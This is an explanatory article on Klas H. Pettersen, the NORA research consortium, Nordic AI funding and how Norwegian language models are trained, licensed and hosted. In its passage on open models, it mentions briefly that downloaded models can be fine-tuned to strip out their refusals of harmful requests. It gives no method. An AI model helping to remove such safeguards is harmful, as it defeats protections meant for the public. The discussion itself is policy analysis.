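# Klas H. Pettersen on generative AI and Norwegian language models

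## Who Klas H. Pettersen is and what NORA does

Klas H. Pettersen is a Norwegian physicist and neuroscientist who led the Norwegian Artificial Intelligence Research Consortium (NORA) from 2019 to 2025. NORA is a national network of universities, university colleges and research institutes that work on artificial intelligence (AI), machine learning and robotics. Pettersen was its chief executive in November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and writes text on request. His job already touched on how much Norway should spend on AI research and whether a small country needs its own language models or can rely on foreign ones, and the release made these questions more important.

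### From physics to NORA

Pettersen took a master's degree in physics at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in 2000, focusing on quantum mechanics and relativity. After working briefly as a consultant, he moved to the Norwegian University of Life Sciences (NMBU), where he finished a doctorate in theoretical neuroscience in 2007. He spent part of the doctoral period at Harvard Medical School. He then held research posts at NMBU from 2008 to 2013 and at the University of Oslo's Faculty of Medicine from 2014 to 2019, with stays at the University of California San Diego. According to Simula's (2025) career summary, much of this work applied methods from physics, mathematics, computer science and AI to the mechanisms of the brain. He therefore came to AI as a scientist who used it to study the brain rather than language.

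According to his University of Oslo staff page, Pettersen's duties at NORA were to head the secretariat, coordinate joint initiatives among the partners, draw up strategies with them, and work with authorities and government funding agencies to develop the field in Norway. His work with funders is relevant context for his remarks on research money.

Simula, a Norwegian research organisation and one of NORA's founding partners, announced on 9 April 2025 that Pettersen would become director of its centre SimulaMet on 1 August. His SimulaMet staff page lists his research interests as AI, machine learning, deep learning and neuroscience. Michael Solvang has since taken over as NORA's chief executive.

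### A consortium of universities and institutes

Six universities and Simula announced NORA on 2 October 2018 in Khrono, a newspaper for Norwegian higher education. The six were the universities of Agder, Bergen and Oslo, NMBU, OsloMet and UiT The Arctic University of Norway. In the founding text, included in Simula's *NORA*, the first board promised meeting places for researchers and students, joint research projects, help for start-ups and a push for European research funding. The board had not yet advertised the post of general manager. *Is your research within artificial intelligence, machine learning, and robotics?*, a June 2021 article by Østfold University College for its staff, says NORA was established on 21 November 2018.

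By the time of that article, the network had twelve partners. The national network did not include every important group, since NTNU, home to the NorwAI research centre, which builds Norwegian language models, was not a partner. Pettersen (2023), in *Status of AI in the Nordic Countries*, his slides for a talk that October, counted 8 universities, 3 university colleges and 5 research institutes. The University of Oslo's *Research Coordinator for Research School at NORA*, a job advertisement with a deadline in June 2026, lists the current figures as 8 universities, 5 university colleges and 4 research institutes.

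According to its statutes, NORA comes under the University of Oslo and is not a separate legal entity. The university employs the secretariat's staff, eight people as of 2026. NORA's highest authority is the annual meeting of the partners, which elects a board of seven. Each partner has one vote at the meeting, regardless of size. Membership fees, which rise with the size of the institution, are the main source of income. NORA may earn money in other ways, but it may not go into debt or commit itself beyond the funds it has, unless the partners' meeting has approved the commitment.

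Much of this small office's work is education. In January 2022 the Research Council of Norway, the state research funding agency, gave NORA money to run a national research school in AI until 2029. The school does not award degrees but arranges intensive courses and exchanges for doctoral students, who remain enrolled at their own universities. Membership is free for any doctoral student in Norway whose project involves AI, machine learning or robotics, according to an invitation to a seminar with Pettersen from dScience (2022), the University of Oslo's centre for data science. NORA now has a second school, for the humanities and social questions about AI. Such schools address a gap in teaching. According to Østfold University College, most Norwegian institutions did research on AI in 2021, but their courses were fragmented, and nobody in the country taught some parts of the subject.

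NORA.startup, the network's arm for new companies, connects them with incubators (organisations that help young firms with premises and advice) and academic researchers, so that research results are more likely to become products. By Pettersen's count, it had more than 30 AI companies in June 2022.

### Language models in plain terms

NORA's first board described AI as the methods that let machines learn from experience, adapt to new situations and perform tasks that people usually think of as reserved for humans. This definition is broad, covering both chess programs and X-ray analysis. Generative AI is AI that produces text, images or other content in response to instructions. One example is ChatGPT, which is built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

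These pieces are tokens. A token is a word or part of a word that the model handles as one unit; the Norwegian *språkmodell*, "language model", might split into *språk* and *modell*. Suppose the text so far is *Hovedstaden i Norge er*, "The capital of Norway is". The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Oslo* might get 0.9 and *Bergen* 0.01, while thousands of other tokens share what is left. The program then picks a token, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A full answer is the result of many such steps. Written out, the probability of a text made of tokens w₁ to wₙ is a product with one factor for each step:

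P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Training uses the same calculation on existing text. At each position, the program compares the model's prediction with the actual next token and computes a penalty of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. If the next token is *Oslo* and its probability was 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1; if its probability was only 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, slightly to lower the penalty. After billions of tokens, the parameters encode spelling, grammar and many facts, because these help to predict text. They also encode the slant of the training texts. A model trained on little Norwegian text will predict Norwegian poorly.

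A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters. NorwAI's models range from 350 million to 45 billion parameters, according to *NorwAI’s Large Language Models* (2026).

This first, broad training produces a base model, a general model that others adapt to their own uses. It is good at continuing a text but less good at doing what a user asks. Fine-tuning, a shorter and later stage of training, adapts it to a task or to following instructions. In *Large Language Models at University of Oslo*, Erik Velldal (2024) described his group's first ChatGPT-type models as only base models, which needed further training on instructions and on preferences between answers before they could do the open-ended problem solving that people expect from a chatbot.

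A group that wants a Norwegian base model can train one from scratch, starting with random parameters and a large collection of Norwegian text. It can also take an existing model, perhaps one trained mostly on English, and train it further on Norwegian, which is called continued pretraining. This requires an open model, meaning one whose parameters anyone may download, run and adapt within the terms of its licence. The group can't do this with a model available only through a company's website, because the company keeps the parameters to itself.

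Both routes require compute, the processing power used to train and run a model. Most of it comes from graphics processors, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. Hans A. Eide of Sigma2, which provides Norway's national supercomputing services, told Aakre in *Big steps towards a Norwegian answer to ChatGPT* that doubling the number of processors cuts training time roughly in half.

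Digital sovereignty is the degree to which a country can control the data, models and machines it depends on. In *Tale på NORA årskonferanse for 2026*, a speech to NORA's annual conference, Norway's research minister, Sigrun Aasland (2026), called it a balance between dependence on international suppliers and self-sufficiency, and said that Norway could not manage it alone.

### What a network can do about building models

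NORA's office has eight people and is funded mainly by membership fees, so it cannot train a large language model by itself. It would need specialists, text collections and a great deal of computing time, and its statutes do not let it borrow to pay for them. The statutes do not rule out such work, since their open-ended list of tasks includes joint research projects between partners. NORA can bring research groups together, help them write applications, train doctoral students who may later build models, and lobby ministries and funders. Østfold University College listed this lobbying among the benefits of joining because it considered national funds for AI research too small, and NORA planned to raise the issue with the institutions that distribute them.

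According to NORA.LLM's *Norwegian Large Language Models*, the Language Technology Group at the University of Oslo coordinates the NORA.LLM collection of large language models, with the National Library's AI laboratory and the national computing services as collaborators. The collection grew out of three research projects on language technology and European research infrastructure, although its name makes it sound like the NORA secretariat's product. The Language Technology Group, which is Velldal's group, also trained the models. Aakre reported that the developers were planning a national infrastructure for large Norwegian models together with others in the NORA network.

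NORA's influence on policy is harder to measure. Aasland told the 2026 conference that NORA was "an important coordinating body and a go-to for the government", and that it had been part of a Norwegian delegation to Canada that March. As a minister addressing her hosts, she was probably being polite, and neither remark identifies a decision that NORA changed. Still, its inclusion in the delegation shows that the ministry treats the network as a representative of Norwegian AI research. None of this makes Pettersen responsible for the models that member institutions built while he was in office, or shows what he thought of them.

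### His outlook before ChatGPT

In his first years at NORA, Pettersen spoke mostly about the network. When the Research Council paid for a yearly Nordic symposium for young AI researchers, he said the grant was a step towards NORA becoming "an internationally known AI research and education network" (NORA, 2020).

The Oslo office of CLAIRE, a confederation of European AI laboratories, opened on 3 June 2021 with NORA as host. CLAIRE's page about the office carries a broader statement, attributed here to Pettersen because his portrait accompanies it, though no name is printed. The page lists a November 2022 meeting as upcoming, so the statement very probably predates ChatGPT. It begins "We are still in the early days of AI" and says that people see only the outlines of how AI will influence their lives. It also says that many of the most important algorithms depend on large collaborations across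 disciplines, and that "we", which could mean researchers in Norway or in Europe, need good ways to organise them. It adds that algorithms "may reflect our values and biases" and that "we should make sure" AI benefits society.

The remark about values later became a common argument for national language models, on the reasoning that a model trained mainly on American text will carry American assumptions. The statement itself is about algorithms in general and recommends collaboration, without specifying which country should build what.

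By the summer of 2022, Pettersen sounded more enthusiastic about AI. Before a business conference in Stavanger on 8 June, he told Norway Summit that AI was "the most important technology of our time". In *Summer Time and the Living is Easy*, a message on NORA's website dated 5 July, he wrote that the field was heading into "a nice and warm AI summer". The phrase plays on "AI winter", the usual term for periods when disappointment with AI made funding and interest collapse.

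As evidence for the change of season, Pettersen wrote that more people than ever were working in the field and that companies such as Google and Facebook, governments and research funds were spending more than ever. In Sweden, he noted, the Knut and Alice Wallenberg Foundation was adding 725 million Swedish kronor to a research programme called WASP, bringing its total donation to 4.9 billion. Denmark had just opened a Pioneer Centre for AI with 352.4 million Danish kroner. He acknowledged that Norway had seen no investments of that kind, then described what it did have: the new research school, a project to build a shared computing resource named the Norwegian AI Cloud, and a European Union grant for a centre that would make academic algorithms more available to small firms and the public sector.

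He also praised *Nordic Machine Intelligence*, a journal that the research community owns and that charges no fees. But he was proudest that Norwegian researchers had come together. He wrote that building an AI ecosystem was "mostly about building a community", and mentioned the 120 researchers who had met in Stavanger that June.

The message does not mention language models. The only AI system he named was AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, because it had been the subject of a lecture at the conference. He was right that interest in AI was about to grow, and his reasons were sound, if incomplete, but he did not predict in the message that a chatbot would reach the general public within five months.

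### From ChatGPT to SimulaMet

- November 2022: OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit organisation, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in the training of the most powerful AI systems.
- 2023: The Norwegian government promised at least one billion kroner over five years for research on AI and digital technologies, the programme behind the Research Council of Norway's *The Artificial Intelligence Initiative*.
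- 13 October 2023: Pettersen gave his talk on the state of AI in the Nordic countries in Oslo.
- 1 August 2025: Pettersen became director of SimulaMet.

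## His public statements of 2023 on research funding, open models and risk

The fullest known record of Pettersen's public statements on AI in the year after ChatGPT's release is the set of slides he showed in Oslo on 13 October 2023, at the event Nordic Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence. On most of them he compared national strategies and research programmes, and on the last few he asked what the region should do next. Because the slides don't include what he said while presenting them, they are better evidence of the subjects he covered than of his opinions.

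### Four strategies and three budgets

Pettersen reviewed the AI strategies of four Nordic governments, from oldest to newest. Finland's 2017 strategy covered all sectors but emphasised energy, wellbeing and transport. Sweden's, from 2018, named general tasks instead of industries: education and training, research, innovation and use, and infrastructure. Denmark's 2019 strategy favoured healthcare, energy and utilities, agriculture and transport. In 2020, Norway chose health, seas and oceans, public administration, energy and mobility. All four strategies predate ChatGPT, and none lists language as a priority.

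He then described the Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence, started by Aalto University, the University of Helsinki and the research centre VTT, but gave no figure for its funding. He put the total funding of Sweden's WASP at 6 billion Swedish kronor from 2015 until at least 2031. WASP pays for basic research, a graduate school and the recruitment of academics from abroad. Denmark's Pioneer Centre for AI had more than 350 million Danish kroner for 13 years, from the Danish National Research Foundation and four other foundations. One of its seven research groups works on speech and language. For Norway he presented NORA, a network with no research budget on that scale.

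The Norwegian government had announced its research pledge of at least one billion kroner five weeks before the talk, on 7 September, for the years 2024 to 2028. Spread evenly over the years, the sums look like this (the euro amounts use approximate 2023 exchange rates):

| Funding | Total | Period | Average per year | Euros per year | Euros per inhabitant per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden: WASP | SEK 6 billion | 2015–2031 | SEK 375 million | 35 million | 3.3 |
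| Denmark: Pioneer Centre for AI | DKK 350 million | 13 years | DKK 27 million | 3.6 million | 0.6 |
| Norway: government pledge | NOK 1 billion | 2024–2028 | NOK 200 million | 18 million | 3.2 |

By this measure Norway's pledge is about half of WASP's funding in total and roughly equal to it per inhabitant. But the rows cover different things. WASP is a single, mostly privately funded programme that also covers autonomous systems and software. The Danish figure is for a single centre. Norway's billion is state money for a much wider field that includes digital security, quantum technology and the effects of technology on society.

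The Norwegian money also came on top of existing grants. Tanja Storsul, who led the Research Council's expert group on the billion, put the council's AI spending at about 700 million kroner a year, which the billion would raise to 900 million. Her figures are in *Frukostseminar om KI-satsinga med den rådgivande ekspertgruppa til Forskningsrådet* (2023), slides she and the council's Olaug Råd presented that November. Comparing those 900 million with WASP alone would be just as misleading, since Sweden has other AI research too.

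In July 2022 Pettersen had written that Norway had seen no investments like those of its neighbours. That was fair if he meant large, long-term programmes with AI in their name, but not if he meant all Norwegian spending on AI research, which by 2023 was considerable but spread over many separate grants. The pledge gave Norway the kind of programme he had found lacking, though Sweden's had a nine-year head start.

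More money does not guarantee a better position. IKT-Norge's *Kunstig intelligens*, a 2025 comparison of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden on 27 indicators, ranked Finland first and Norway last. IKT-Norge, which commissioned it, is the trade association of Norway's technology companies, which stand to gain if politicians think the country is behind. The method is also crude, because the best country on each indicator gets four points and the worst gets one, whatever the size of the gap. Norway came last in the share of companies that use AI, with 21% against 28% in first-placed Denmark. It also came last in AI patents, with 22 against Sweden's 285 in an older count.

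In the same comparison, Norway ranks first in public funding for AI, with 468 million US dollars in 2023, against 216 million in Finland, 131 million in Denmark and 57 million in Sweden. IKT-Norge suggests that Norway's many public AI projects, especially in its hospital trusts, may explain the lead. The sum is about seven times what the Research Council spent on AI, so it must include much more than research grants. Sweden's figure is probably low partly because the main donor to WASP is a private foundation. Whether Norway is the region's biggest public spender on AI or a latecomer therefore depends on what one counts.

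### What the research billion was for

Pettersen had a small formal part in deciding how to use the billion. The Research Council appointed him to Storsul's advisory group of 13 experts. The council also held open meetings from 6 to 8 November 2023, with 200 participants, and received more than 110 written proposals. On 24 November, NORA and the University of Bergen held a seminar on what Norway should do with a billion for AI, according to UiB AI's *Årsrapport 2023*, the annual report of the university's AI network.

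The government had set three tracks for the money: the consequences of AI for society, digital technology as a research field in itself, and the use of that technology for innovation in business, the public sector and science. The experts delivered their first advice, the Research Council of Norway's *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen*, on 15 November. Thirteen people put their names to the memo, so it is not evidence of Pettersen's individual views.

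The group narrowed the field from all digital technologies to AI and the technologies that are related to it or make it possible. It placed large infrastructure for generative language models, and data and computing infrastructure for machine learning, outside its mandate, but added that some benefits of the research would depend on such infrastructure. The billion was therefore not meant to fund a Norwegian ChatGPT, although it could pay for research needed to build one.

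The group divided Norway's needs into two kinds. The first covered health, clean energy, fish farming and shipping, where Norway had an industry that could profit from research, or might develop one. The second covered support for the Norwegian language, digital security and the public sector, where the country had to develop its own knowledge whether or not it had an international advantage. Foreign companies have little commercial reason to put Norwegian first. Elsewhere in the memo, the members counted language technology among Norway's long research traditions and called it important for developing and understanding future language models.

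They wrote that the billion alone could do little about all the problems AI raised but could set a direction for other funds to follow. By 2030 they wanted Norway to be a recognised driving force in selected areas of AI, first in the Nordic countries and Europe, and to have some political influence on the technology's direction.

The Research Council's board chose to concentrate the money. In February 2024 it set aside 850 million kroner for four to six interdisciplinary centres, each to run for five years, according to the Research Council of Norway's *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024). It ended up with six. The Research Council's *The Norwegian government's billion-kroner investment* describes them as centres for research on AI's effects on society, on the technology itself and on innovation. Aasland told NORA's conference in 2026 that the centres had received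 1.3 billion kroner. That would be about 43 million a year for each centre over five years, close to what Denmark's single centre gets.

The Research Council of Norway also lists smaller sums of 62 million kroner for 30 doctoral projects in companies and public bodies, 15 million for a Nordic call on the responsible use of AI, and 1 million for a pilot project with South Korea. It expected more than 600 AI projects to spend a billion kroner in 2025, somewhat more than the 900 million a year that the experts had foreseen.

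Simula, Pettersen's later employer, hosts SURE-AI, one of the six centres, and takes part in two others. At SURE-AI's opening, he moderated a panel on the "sustainability paradox of AI", a phrase from SimulaMet's *The opening of Norway’s new centre for sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI*.

### LeCun's case for an open base model

Pettersen titled the closing slides of his October talk "The Nordic Region in 2030 – which path should we take?" He quoted Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, under this heading. LeCun had testified on 19 September 2023 at a US Senate hearing on AI and national security.

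In the passages that Pettersen selected, LeCun describes AI as a foundation for other technologies, like the microprocessor, the personal computer, the internet and the mobile device. He argues that the internet and mobile networks progressed quickly because people shared the underlying technology openly. He sees a role for both proprietary and open models, but says that an open base model should be "the foundation on which industry can build a vibrant ecosystem", and that it would become a common standard as the internet did in the mid-1990s.

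The comparison is with the web of the 1990s, when anyone could write a browser or open an online shop without a licence from a rival, because the rules for exchanging web pages were public. Companies competed over what they built on top of those rules. With an open base model, one organisation pays for the first and most expensive round of training, and others adapt the result. A hospital could fine-tune the model on its own documents and run it on its own machines. A research group could continue the pretraining in a small language, as the developers of Borealis, a later Norwegian model, did with a base model from Google.

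This argument is persuasive on cost but weaker on control. Any engineer can write a new program from the web's published rules, but whoever downloads a base model usually gets the parameters without the training data or the computers needed to make the next version. One company also decides whether there will be a next version and on what terms. Meta had released its own open model, Llama 2, that July, so LeCun was recommending to the senators a strategy his employer already followed.

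The main objection to open models is that nobody can recall parameters after their release. Suppose a model proves useful for breaking into computer systems. A company that keeps the model on its own servers can block the requests, close accounts or retrain the model. If thousands of people have downloaded it, the company can correct only its own copy, and others can use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals of harmful requests. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, put the objection bluntly in 2023, with Llama 2 as his example. "Dangerous technology should not be open source, whether it's bio-weapons or software," he said, according to the news site DailyAI.

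LeCun's concession that some models should stay closed partly answers the concern about open release. A developer can test a model and withhold it if it would add much to what criminals can already do. Supporters of open models also point out that outsiders can inspect them more thoroughly, and that without them whole countries would depend on a few companies' prices and rules. Still, testing before release protects people only if it finds the danger, and fine-tuning may later bring out abilities that the testers missed. The dispute is therefore mostly about how capable a model has to be before an irreversible release becomes reckless. Releasing a modest model that mainly adds good Norwegian is much easier to justify than releasing the most powerful base model of its day.

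Pettersen included both LeCun's recommendation and his reservation, and he quoted no opponent. He evidently thought the argument worth showing to a Nordic audience. It is unclear how far he agreed with it, because speakers also use quotations to start a discussion.

### The pause letter and the risks of generative AI

Tegmark also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which called in a March 2023 letter for a pause on all AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety rules, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. Pettersen is not known to have commented on the letter, or to have discussed ChatGPT or a Norwegian language model in any press article or interview from 2022 or 2023.

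The closest thing to a statement on risk under his name is the expert group's memo on research needs. The members did not discuss a pause, but they wrote that AI would have large consequences for society, some impossible to foresee, and listed surveillance, disinformation, influence on elections and job losses among the topics to study.

The group's most specific warning about generative AI concerned training data. A model reproduces the biases in the material it learns from, and the group expected generative AI to do so on a larger scale. The members were concerned about discrimination by sex, skin colour or place of residence, and also that large models learn from very little Norwegian text and few Norwegian images and medical records. They asked for research on how AI affects Norwegian and Sami language and culture, and wanted AI used in Norway to reflect Norwegian values. Their point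 about bias is close to the earlier statement beside Pettersen's portrait on the CLAIRE page, but the group went further by tying it to Norway.

Local training data would not remove the problem, because Norwegian text can pass on Norwegian prejudices even if it teaches a model more about Norway. The University of Bergen's *AI at Infomedia* describes a study, co-authored by the language researcher Samia Touileb, in which some popular Norwegian, Danish and Swedish models produced harmful and gender-biased stereotypes.

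The experts also considered much of the technology immature. They wanted systems that show how uncertain their answers are, so that a doctor, say, can tell a firm prediction from a guess. They criticised the habit of improving models by using ever more data and electricity, and proposed research on smaller models that do nearly as well. They were worried about science too, writing that researchers had often applied machine learning wrongly and that language models made such mistakes more likely because they were so easy to use.

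### The Nordic centre

The closing slides of Pettersen's October talk also include a proposal for a "Nordic AI knowledge center for management of artificial intelligence". Beside it, he asked how the region could use AI to become more competitive "without compromising individual rights". He did not write whose idea the centre was.

The Nordic Council of Ministers, through which the Nordic governments cooperate, was considering something similar at the time. UiB AI reports that the council invited the universities of Lund, Aalborg and Bergen to apply for money for a "Nordic AI Hub", and that they applied before the end of 2023. Lund and Aalborg had approached Bergen about it in March, seven months before Pettersen's talk. The hub was meant to strengthen cooperation between disciplines at Nordic and Baltic institutions, which is not quite the same as managing AI, so the two plans may have been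 separate. Either way, the slide doesn't prove that Pettersen came up with the centre. The trade site Datacenter Forum reported that a Nordic-Baltic centre called New Nordics AI opened in 2025.

NORA joined a different Nordic project, the Nordic AIR partnership. On 26 February 2025 it signed an agreement in Stockholm with WASP, the Finnish and Danish centres from Pettersen's slides, and CADIA, an Icelandic AI laboratory. The plan came out of talks at the 2024 Nordic AI Meet, NORA's symposium for young researchers. According to the Pioneer Centre for AI's *National Academic AI Centers in the Nordics Formalize Collaboration* (2025), the partnership is meant to give universities a stronger common voice and politicians better advice on AI.

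Pettersen's comment on the signing is more direct than anything on his slides. He said it was important to work with reliable partners who share one's values in "a more polarized and less predictable world", and he named transparency, trust and democratic values as the core of the partnership. Pettersen spoke only of collaboration, but CADIA's director, Kristinn Rúnar Þórisson, went further and said the Nordic countries should develop their own AI technology so that others would not dictate its nature.

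## Building Norwegian language models: text, compute and control

A professor and a media executive in Norway were making a similar argument two years before Þórisson, and the professor's group was training models.

### The case for a national model in 2023

Jon Atle Gulla, the NTNU professor who heads NorwAI, announced in January 2023 that the centre would build a model with 20 billion parameters. The work had begun in 2020, but NorwAI acknowledged that public interest in ChatGPT had spurred it on. Gulla wanted Norway to keep its digital independence and escape a monopoly of international technology companies, which were unlikely to give Norwegian as much attention as English.

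Sven Størmer Thaulow, then technology and data chief of the media group Schibsted, argued for a Norwegian language model at a meeting with Norwegian media executives in Bergen on 10 May. According to NorwAI's *A national call for cooperation*, he said such a model would write better Norwegian, since he estimated that only 0.36% of ChatGPT's training text was in the language. It would also give Norway control of its own infrastructure at a time when AI was becoming a global race in industrial policy. Finally, it would reflect Norwegian values, which he said mattered because children were using ChatGPT almost as a personal textbook and Norwegian society had always controlled its textbooks. In *The importance of Nordic large language models*, Thaulow gave the same reasons for the whole Nordic region and quoted the Bergen researcher Jill Walker Rettberg, who calls ChatGPT "multilingual but monocultural".

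Better Norwegian is the weakest of these reasons in the long run, because a foreign company can fix this by training on more Norwegian text. Control is a more lasting reason, because the owner of a foreign model still sets the price and the terms, however good the model becomes. Erik Velldal of the University of Oslo told Aakre that people who work with sensitive health data need to decide where and how a program processes the data, which requires models they can run on their own machines.

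Gulla and Thaulow both had a stake in the outcome. Gulla's centre built the models, and Schibsted supplied text and sat on the project's steering committee. Thaulow was nonetheless frank that Norway had the skilled people to build a large model but lacked the huge amounts of text and computing power it requires.

### Collecting the text

Norway has an unusually good starting point in its National Library, which must by law collect and preserve what Norwegians publish. The library has digitised almost every book in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers published in the country, according to de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. Their project, Mímir, a collaboration between the library, the University of Oslo and NTNU, assembled 82 billion words, including some text in English and other Nordic languages. Without the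 books and newspapers whose rights publishers control, the collection had 40 billion words.

The amount of text varies greatly between the country's languages. NbAiLab's *borealis2-26b-a4b-preview*, the documentation for a 2026 model from the National Library's AI laboratory, lists 24.3 billion words in Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, and 1.1 billion in Nynorsk, the other official form. Northern Sami has 42 million words, South Sami 2.5 million and Lule Sami 1.9 million, about as many as twenty novels. The developers repeated the Nynorsk text ten times so that Bokmål would not dominate the training. Repetition gives a language more weight, but it adds no new words or facts. The library's adviser Brygfjeld points out in *Large Language Models for Norwegian Contexts* that some Sami languages do not have enough digital text.

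### Settling the rights

Having a copy of a newspaper does not give the library the right to train a model on it. In late 2023, organisations representing Norwegian rights-holders asked the government for compensation if developers used their material. The culture ministry first wanted to know what the material was worth, and the purpose of Mímir was to find out.

The researchers trained four main models of 7 billion parameters each, two on the collection with protected books and newspapers and two on the collection without them. In each pair, one model started from scratch and the other from Mistral 7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI. All four were trained on the same number of tokens, so that none had the advantage of longer training. The team then further trained nine copies of the from-scratch model built without protected text, each on a different selection, such as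 newspapers, non-fiction or translated books. Across 28 tasks, books and newspapers together tended to improve a model, while fiction seemed to make it worse.

The result on fiction calls for some caution. De la Rosa and colleagues tested mainly comprehension, factual knowledge, translation and correct language, and few of these tasks measure what a model might learn from novels. They also trained only one model on each selection, so small differences could be due to chance.

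Still, the finding gave both sides a basis for negotiation. In the 2025 budget, Parliament asked the library to provide language models for Norwegian society and allocated 20 million kroner to the library and another 20 million for computing time through Sigma2. On 19 December 2025 the library signed a contract with Kopinor, which licenses copyrighted work on behalf of authors and publishers. Under Kopinor's *Avtale om bruk av opphavsrettslig beskyttet materiale i trening av norske språkmodeller* (2026), the state pays 45 million kroner a year, adjusted for inflation, for the use of newspaper text. The contract does not cover books, magazines, the trade press or photographs. Publishers may withdraw their material from future training, and the library may not pass the text collection on to other companies or build specialised models that deliver news.

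Greger (2026) reports in *Historisk KI-avtale gir norske journalister flere tusen på konto før jul* that publishers keep half the money and journalists who write text share the other half. Many will receive 2,000 to 4,000 kroner before Christmas 2026, and a few at small papers up to 10,000. Pernille Børset of the publishers' association told Greger it had been hard to settle on a price because nobody had done this before. The library's 2026 collection contains 3.5 billion words from these newspapers before repetition, so the price is roughly 1.3 øre per word per year, or 6 kroner for a 500-word article. For now the library can use only text published through 2024, although the newest articles are the most valuable.

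The contract does not cover the earlier training of any model the library builds on, even though its preamble says global technology companies built generative AI largely through unlawful use of creative work. Norway can therefore pay its own journalists properly and still start from a foreign model whose makers did not pay for the work they trained it on.

### Starting from nothing or from a foreign model

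In the winter of 2023–2024, the University of Oslo's Language Technology Group tried both routes. It trained two models from scratch and continued the pretraining of a third, Mistral 7B, using the same Norwegian text for all three. NORA.LLM's *NorMistral-7b-warm* includes early test results, some of which are shown below with those of the original Mistral model. Higher scores are better, and the number of examples is how many solved tasks the model was given before the one it had to solve.

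| Test | From scratch | Mistral, continued in Norwegian | Original Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a review is positive (16 examples) | 80.1 | 87.3 | 84.8 |
| Reading comprehension (2 examples) | 48.5 | 66.5 | 71.7 |
| Correcting grammar (32 examples) | 42.1 | 48.5 | 30.6 |
| Translating English to Bokmål (5 examples) | 52.1 | 57.7 | 36.3 |

The continued model beat the from-scratch model on all four tests. It also wrote much better Norwegian than the original Mistral, judging by its grammar and translation scores. But the original was better at reading comprehension, perhaps because the extra Norwegian training overwrote some of what the model had learned from English.

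Continued pretraining of a foreign company's model saves a Norwegian group little compute compared with training from scratch, if the amount of new text is the same. NorwAI used 5,100 hours of graphics-processor time to train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch and 4,600 hours to continue training an existing one of the same size, according to *NorwAI’s Large Language Models*. But with continued pretraining, the group also benefits from all the text and compute that the foreign company has already put into the model.

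Norwegian developers have turned to building on international models instead of training their own from scratch. NorwAI's largest model trained from scratch, with 23 billion parameters, dates from 2023. Thaulow had announced one of 40 to 50 billion for that autumn, but NorwAI reached 47 billion only in 2024, by further training Mixtral, a Mistral AI model. The later *NorMistral-11b-warm*, from the Oslo group LTG, also starts from a Mistral model. Teigland, the acting director of the Language Council of Norway, wrote in *Norden sammen for bedre språkmodeller* (September 2026) that the best national models so far all build on large international ones, and that Norway has neither the text nor the money to make big base models from scratch.

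### How much compute one model takes

The Oslo models make it possible to check that judgement with simple arithmetic. Aakre reported that they had about 7 billion parameters and had read over 30 billion words six times. A standard estimate of the compute for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens the model reads, and C the number of additions and multiplications. The 6 comes from how training works. To predict a token, the program does about two calculations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

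The formula needs tokens, not words. NORA.LLM counted 34 billion tokens in 26.7 billion words of Norwegian, or about 1.27 tokens per word. With that ratio:

- Tokens read: 30 billion × 6 × 1.27 ≈ 229 billion
- Compute: 6 × 7 billion × 229 billion ≈ 9.6 × 10²¹ calculations

The developers' own figure is 1.22 × 10²², about a quarter higher. They used a more detailed formula, and a fifth of the model's 260 billion training tokens were computer code.

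Training one model took around 70,000 hours of graphics-processor time on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. That is about eight years on a single processor or three days on a thousand, and LUMI has more than 10,000. A small country can therefore train a model of this size if it has a share in such a machine.

A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as many tokens, would need a hundred times the compute, which is 7 million processor hours, or all of LUMI for about a month. It would also need 2.3 trillion tokens, so it would have to go through the same Norwegian collection 60 times, learning less each time. Norway could buy the compute if it were willing to pay, but it couldn't buy trillions of words of Norwegian that nobody has written. The Oslo researchers chose 7 billion parameters because they considered it the best size for the Norwegian text they had. Velldal explained that a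 model turns out poorly if it trains on too little material for its size.

Access to computing power has also been a problem. Thaulow said in 2023 that NorwAI's 23-billion-parameter model had occupied NTNU's Idun cluster for three months, and that the centre had booked half of Norway's annual capacity on LUMI for the next one. Norway has since acquired a national supercomputer, Olivia, which Sigma2 is now expanding in response to demand from AI developers.

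### Fine-tuning and hosting

Fine-tuning needs very little compute. Fine-tuning NorwAI's 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions took 38 processor hours, less than a hundredth of its pretraining time. People who can write good examples are the scarce resource. For the instruction set NorwAI used, 53 NTNU students spent three weeks writing nearly 5,000 tasks with answers, most of them about Norwegian culture, while two more students checked the quality.

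Norway has done less to make models refuse harmful requests, which takes more work. Thaulow warned in 2023 that this stage was extensive and labour-intensive, and said Norway would benefit if people did it from a Norwegian linguistic and cultural starting point. NorwAI has not trained any of its models specifically to avoid toxic or offensive text. Gulla wrote in *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond* that the centre had the resources to do only a limited amount.

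Finally, the models need suitable hardware to run. A 7-billion-parameter model works best on a graphics processor with 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, while NorwAI's largest needs about 115 gigabytes across several processors. Small companies and public agencies therefore asked NorwAI to host the models. Gulla replied in April 2025 that the centre had neither the mandate nor the money to do this permanently. By September it was setting up a service with the telecom company Telenor, which has its own AI data centre in Oslo.

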